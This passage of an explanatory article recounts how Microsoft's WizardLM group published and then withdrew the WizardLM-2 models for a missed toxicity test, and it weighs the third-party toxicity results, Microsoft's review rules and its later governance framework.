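| April 16, 16:02 | Wednesday, 00:02 | Slashdot readers are already discussing the removal and the group's apology |

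The third time comes from an archive link in another saved card on Hugging Face. The fourth is the time of the first reader comment on Slashdot, assuming the site shows US Eastern time.

The release post therefore stayed online for more than six hours, and the removal came no later than about 24 hours after the announcement. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that the removal came "a few hours" after the release, which fits these limits. The longest possible interval is "a day". The weights may have been taken down before the post, since the archived copy shows only that the post was still online.

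At first, the public didn't know why the models had disappeared. Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing* reported that links on GitHub and Hugging Face led to error pages. AI News summarized a post by one X user who wondered whether the group had released the models too early.

The group then apologized on X in a post dated April 16, which Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces. The group wrote that it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new release process, so it had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity testing. Toxicity testing measures how often a model produces insulting, threatening or otherwise harmful text. The group said it was completing the test quickly and, according to AI News, promised to re-release the models as soon as possible.

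Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, which leaves the group's short post as the main first-hand explanation. The Information reported, citing an employee, that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve models before publication. The group's account is plausible but incomplete. Hugging Face dates the last changes to the group's earlier models to January 2024 or before, which fits a gap of several months. The post doesn't explain how WizardLM-2 could go online under Microsoft's name without anyone noticing the missing test.

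### Copies and the loss of older models

Deleting the originals did little to limit access. One user had converted the 8x22B model into compressed versions that need less memory. On April 16 another user thanked them for the "quick work" in *And Poof. The Wizard Vanished*, a thread Phil337 opened on the converted copy's page. A listing for a copy of the smaller model, *microsoft WizardLM 2 7B* (2024), is also dated April 16.

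People could also use the models without downloading the files. AI News reported that OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, had added both published models, charging $0.65 per million tokens for the larger one. Android Authority found a link to a list of copies in the group's own Discord channel.

The Apache 2.0 license made the copies hard to challenge because it gives everyone an irrevocable right to copy, change and redistribute the work. The uploaders kept that license on their pages. Microsoft might have argued that the group had no authority to grant the license, but there is no sign that it tried. The copies remained in use, and Hugging Face later showed 9,808 downloads of one 8x22B copy in a month.

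The group's older models disappeared too. On April 26, the GitHub user ethanc8 (2024) wrote in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* that the group seemed to have deleted all of its models. The user began a list of copies, including four versions of WizardMath, but had not checked them against the originals and advised caution. Unlike WizardLM-2, the older models had been public for months, and other people had built on them. Any program that downloaded one from its usual address would have stopped working until someone redirected it to a copy.

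Teiss reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was disappointed by the removal, stressed how important the group's models were to the site, and was seeking a solution with Microsoft. In its apology, the group discussed the new release but did not explain why the older models were removed.

### After the withdrawal

The older models were back on Hugging Face by about the end of 2024, when the *WizardLM Team* page, under a different account from the original, listed ten WizardLM, WizardCoder and WizardMath models. Their last-modified dates were all before the withdrawal. New uploads would normally have later dates, so the group had probably hidden or moved the originals instead of deleting them.

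WizardLM-2 was not among the ten, and no official re-release seems to have followed. In June 2026 the group's original Hugging Face account, *WizardLM*, had no public models. It remains unknown whether the group finished the toxicity test or what the result was.

The paper that the model cards listed as "upcoming" does not seem to have appeared either. *Arena Learning* is the closest substitute, but it is mostly about WizardLM-β. On Microsoft's research site, Luo and colleagues describe it as a foundation for "upcoming discussions" of WizardLM-2, so they still expected to publish more. Three months after withdrawing WizardLM-2, Microsoft was hosting research that promoted it. Its researchers had also kept using the model, as a competing model in training and as a benchmark.

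The group then left Microsoft. In May 2025 Wiggers reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent had hired the team to work on Hunyuan, its family of AI models. 杨 (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *消息称腾讯混元徐灿转岗微信WeLM* on August 14, 2026 that Can Xu had recently moved to WeLM, the team that develops language models for Tencent's messaging app WeChat. The article describes Xu as a senior Hunyuan researcher who had led one area of post-training, the work of turning a base model into a usable assistant.

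## What did the missed test show about review before release?

WizardLM-2 went online under Microsoft's name without undergoing a test that Microsoft required. Public accounts of Microsoft's review process differ, so it is unclear which rule the group broke.

### The rule and the board behind it

A Microsoft employee told The Information that the Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model. According to an excerpt on Slashdot, the employee said the board's tests covered harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content.

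Six months earlier, Microsoft had described a narrower role for the board in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), a paper dated October 26, 2023, for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft called it a joint board with OpenAI and traced its procedures to 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or a later deployment. Their teams then prepared detailed documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. GPT-4 was one of the models that went through this process.

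WizardLM-2 does not fit that description well. It was fine-tuned from a model Mistral had already published, and a review by the joint board would have given OpenAI a say in the release of a model built on a competitor's work. The employee may have been describing an internal rule broader than the public one, or using the board's name for Microsoft's review process in general. WizardLM-2 may also have reached one of the thresholds, since its developers rated it just behind a recent version of GPT-4, but Microsoft's paper does not specify the thresholds.

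A test was probably due in any case. In July 2023, Microsoft pledged in *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation* to keep testing its AI systems before release, using systematic measurement and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The pledge applies regardless of how capable a system is. For high-risk systems only, Microsoft also promised that experts independent of the product team would do the red-teaming.

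It is also unknown who could publish to Microsoft's accounts, whether a second person had to approve an upload, or whether there was any technical barrier, though if there was one, it did not stop the WizardLM-2 release.

Some evidence suggests that Microsoft had bypassed the board before, with a much more important model. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes why OpenAI's directors fired Altman, its chief executive. One of their complaints was that he had not told them about a Microsoft test of GPT-4 in India, which went ahead without approval from the two companies' joint safety committee, presumably the same board. He had also told them that the committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

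This account relies on insiders, some of whom were involved in the dispute. If it is right, Microsoft could skip the board's approval even for the kind of model the board existed to review. But Microsoft could end a trial on its own servers at any time, whereas it could not recall published weights.

### Was the model toxic?

The best available evidence comes from two companies that stood to gain from a good result. OctoAI, a start-up that sold access to open models, had just added WizardLM-2 8x22B to its service and kept it there after Microsoft withdrew it. Within days of the release, OctoAI published the results of a toxicity test by Vijil, which sold tests of AI systems, and invited readers to try the model.

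Vijil used 9,900 prompts in nine categories. Some came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset of text that tends to draw toxic continuations. An adversarial model generated others, and red-teaming experts wrote the rest. Vijil used the most provocative prompts in each category, and a separate model judged whether the responses were toxic. The table gives the percentage that passed.

| Category | Prompts | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral 8x22B (its base model) | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
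|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 2,850 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial attacks | 50 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Flirtation | 1,000 | 99.4 | 93.0 | 99.3 |
| Identity attacks | 1,000 | 100 | 86.8 | 99.0 |
| Insult | 1,000 | 96.5 | 75.6 | 95.4 |
| Profanity | 1,000 | 96.4 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
| Severe toxicity | 1,000 | 97.4 | 79.8 | 96.8 |
| Sexually explicit | 1,000 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 99.5 |
| Threat | 1,000 | 100 | 96.6 | 100 |
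| Overall score, as published | 9,900 | 98.33 | 89.46 | 92.93 |
| Average of the nine categories | | 98.33 | 89.46 | 98.49 |

WizardLM-2 was much less toxic than its base model. With one response per prompt, their toxicity rates work out to about 112 failures for WizardLM-2 and 949 for the base model. Almost any instruction tuning might have achieved much of this reduction, because a base model tends to continue abusive text in the same style.

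WizardLM-2 was about as toxic as Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older and smaller model that Mistral had tuned itself. The published scores show WizardLM-2 clearly ahead only because the overall score for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, 92.93, is wrong. That model scored at least 95.4 in every category, so no average of its category scores could be that low. The other two overall scores are plain averages of the nine categories. Calculated the same way, the score for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct is 98.49, slightly above WizardLM-2's. Weighting each category by its number of prompts puts WizardLM-2 slightly ahead, by 98.87 to 98.63.

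A comparison with Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, Mistral's own tuned version of the same base model, would have been more useful, but Mistral did not release it until the day of OctoAI's post.

The overall scores hide differences between the categories. All three models passed every prompt in the continuation category, which made up more than a quarter of the prompts and so raised the total without separating the models. WizardLM-2 did worse than both of the others on adversarial attacks, presumably the category closest to what a determined user would try. It failed two of the 50 prompts, but with so small a sample, its true failure rate on such prompts could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

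Microsoft has not said what its own test involved or what score a model needed. In Vijil's tests, WizardLM-2 8x22B was about as free of toxic output as a model already in wide use, so it would probably have passed any toxicity test that was not unusually strict. Vijil did not test the 7B model, so there is no such evidence for it.

### What a toxicity test leaves out

A toxicity detector scores the wording of an answer, so it may pass a polite and accurate answer to someone who wants help with a weapon or a computer virus. Vijil's results are therefore weak evidence of how readily WizardLM-2 would help with dangerous tasks. This gap matters especially for the WizardLM group's models, because the "sorry" filter in the group's original method probably removed some refusals from the training data.

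OctoAI published only the toxicity results, although Vijil's service could also measure malicious stereotypes, unfair outcomes and unethical responses. Microsoft's 2023 paper describes red-teaming for leaks of personal information. It also describes plans for outside experts to test highly capable new models for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. It is unknown whether the review the group missed would have included such tests. The group mentioned only toxicity in its apology.

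### A formality or a necessary safeguard?

Some people thought the missing test hardly mattered. One reader on Slashdot asked how the software could hurt anyone. Others took "safety testing" to mean censorship, or protection for Microsoft against embarrassing headlines. One recalled Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting neo-Nazi messages soon after it went online. Another thought the group only wanted to add a benchmark result, not to censor the model further. These were quick reactions from people who had not seen any test results.

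Vijil's results give their view better support than they had at the time. Their view is also supported by the fact that Mistral had already published the base model, which was more toxic, under a license that let anyone fine-tune it. Withdrawing WizardLM-2 left that model available. Microsoft now accepts a similar argument for its most capable models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) allows risk assessments to consider how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including other open-weight models.

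But the group published WizardLM-2 without running the test, so it did not know that the result would be reassuring. If the model had turned out to be highly toxic, the copies would have been just as hard to remove. Vijil needed a few days at most for its test, so testing first would not have delayed the release much.

Testing before release matters more for open weights than for a product that a company runs itself. Microsoft released Bing Chat in stages, limited the length of conversations, filtered the output and adjusted these protections as testers found problems. It also had a separate review for products, which assessed a model together with its protections. WizardLM-2 was not part of a product, and Microsoft could not add a filter to a copy on someone else's computer. Testing before release was therefore Microsoft's only chance to find a problem while it could still keep the model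 private.

Even a thorough test has limits, because anyone can fine-tune open weights afterward and weaken their safety training. A good score applies only to the version the developers tested, so a review of open weights also needs to consider how others could modify the model.

The withdrawal is therefore a good reason to review open models before publication, though it does little to show that WizardLM-2 was dangerous. It also gives little reason to make toxicity the main test. Offensive text can be unpleasant and embarrass a company, but practical help with an attack could do much more damage.

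### Would the current rules cover such a release?

Microsoft's framework grew out of voluntary commitments that it and fifteen other AI labs made in May 2024, a month after the withdrawal, though there is no sign that WizardLM-2 prompted them. Microsoft first published the framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later. It covers five kinds of capability:

- helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
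- carrying out cyberattacks
- completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research
- undermining human control
- manipulating people's behavior or beliefs at scale

Toxicity is not on the list. Microsoft first screens a model with benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering, and investigates further only if the model shows frontier capabilities. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release. The framework does not mention the Deployment Safety Board.

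The framework would probably not apply to WizardLM-2. It covers models that are subject to frontier rules in laws such as the EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It also covers fine-tuned models, but only if fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing used to train the base model. If that amount is unknown for another company's base model, Microsoft sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

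A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Even if training had used all 141 billion parameters of WizardLM-2 8x22B for every token, which overstates the cost of a mixture of experts, reaching the threshold would have taken about

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 1.41 × 10^11) ≈ 3.9 × 10^12 tokens.

That is nearly 4 trillion tokens, an amount typical of training a base model from scratch. The first round of training for the closely related WizardLM-β used only 30,000 examples, so fine-tuning WizardLM-2 almost certainly fell far below the threshold.

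The EU's rules for companies that modify general-purpose models would probably not have applied either. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 also set the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute. A company takes on the duties of a provider if its modification uses more than that.

Microsoft's general AI governance program, which covers all its models, is more relevant. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes the program and is the company's third annual account of this work, as Lagonsin (2026) noted in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*. The program's rewritten standard applies to models as well as finished products. The reviewed models include Fara-7B, a small open-weight model that operates a computer. It is about the size of the smaller WizardLM-2 model, so a release like WizardLM-2 should now go through the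 same program.

Employees now start a review by answering a small set of factual questions, and an automated system assigns requirements that match the level of risk. Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases this way between July 2025 and June 2026. Its specialist red team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, so most releases probably rely on automated tests and the product teams' own assessments.

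The WizardLM group said it made its mistake because it did not know the rules, and the new process should help teams in that position. Microsoft has also added quality checks, and 99% of employees have completed a conduct course that includes responsible AI. But a review begins when a team submits a case, so a team that forgets to submit one could still miss it. It is unknown whether Microsoft now has a technical barrier that stops unapproved uploads to its public accounts.

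Many of the program's protections also depend on Microsoft running the model. When its staff tested the image generator MAI-Image-1 without filters, the model produced some harmful images in response to hostile prompts. They then added filters for prompts and images and tested the whole system again. That works for an online service, but someone who downloads open weights can leave out the filters.

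### Later withdrawals

Microsoft has removed other open models since WizardLM-2. In September 2025 it disabled the code repository for VibeVoice, a model that generates speech, and explained in a notice there that people had used the tool in ways that did not fit its stated purpose. The misuse appeared only after the release, so this was a different problem from a missed test.

Microsoft also removed Mage-Flow, a 4-billion-parameter image generation model, from Hugging Face in 2026. The reason is unknown. A user, M-vdBerg, had downloaded the model around July 30 and later put an unaltered copy online. As M-vdBerg explains in *Mage-Flow*, the original license allowed this. Microsoft's researchers had released the model only for research under human oversight, and M-vdBerg repeats that restriction but has no way to enforce it. M-vdBerg offers to take the copy down if a rights holder asks, but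 that would not affect copies others have already downloaded.
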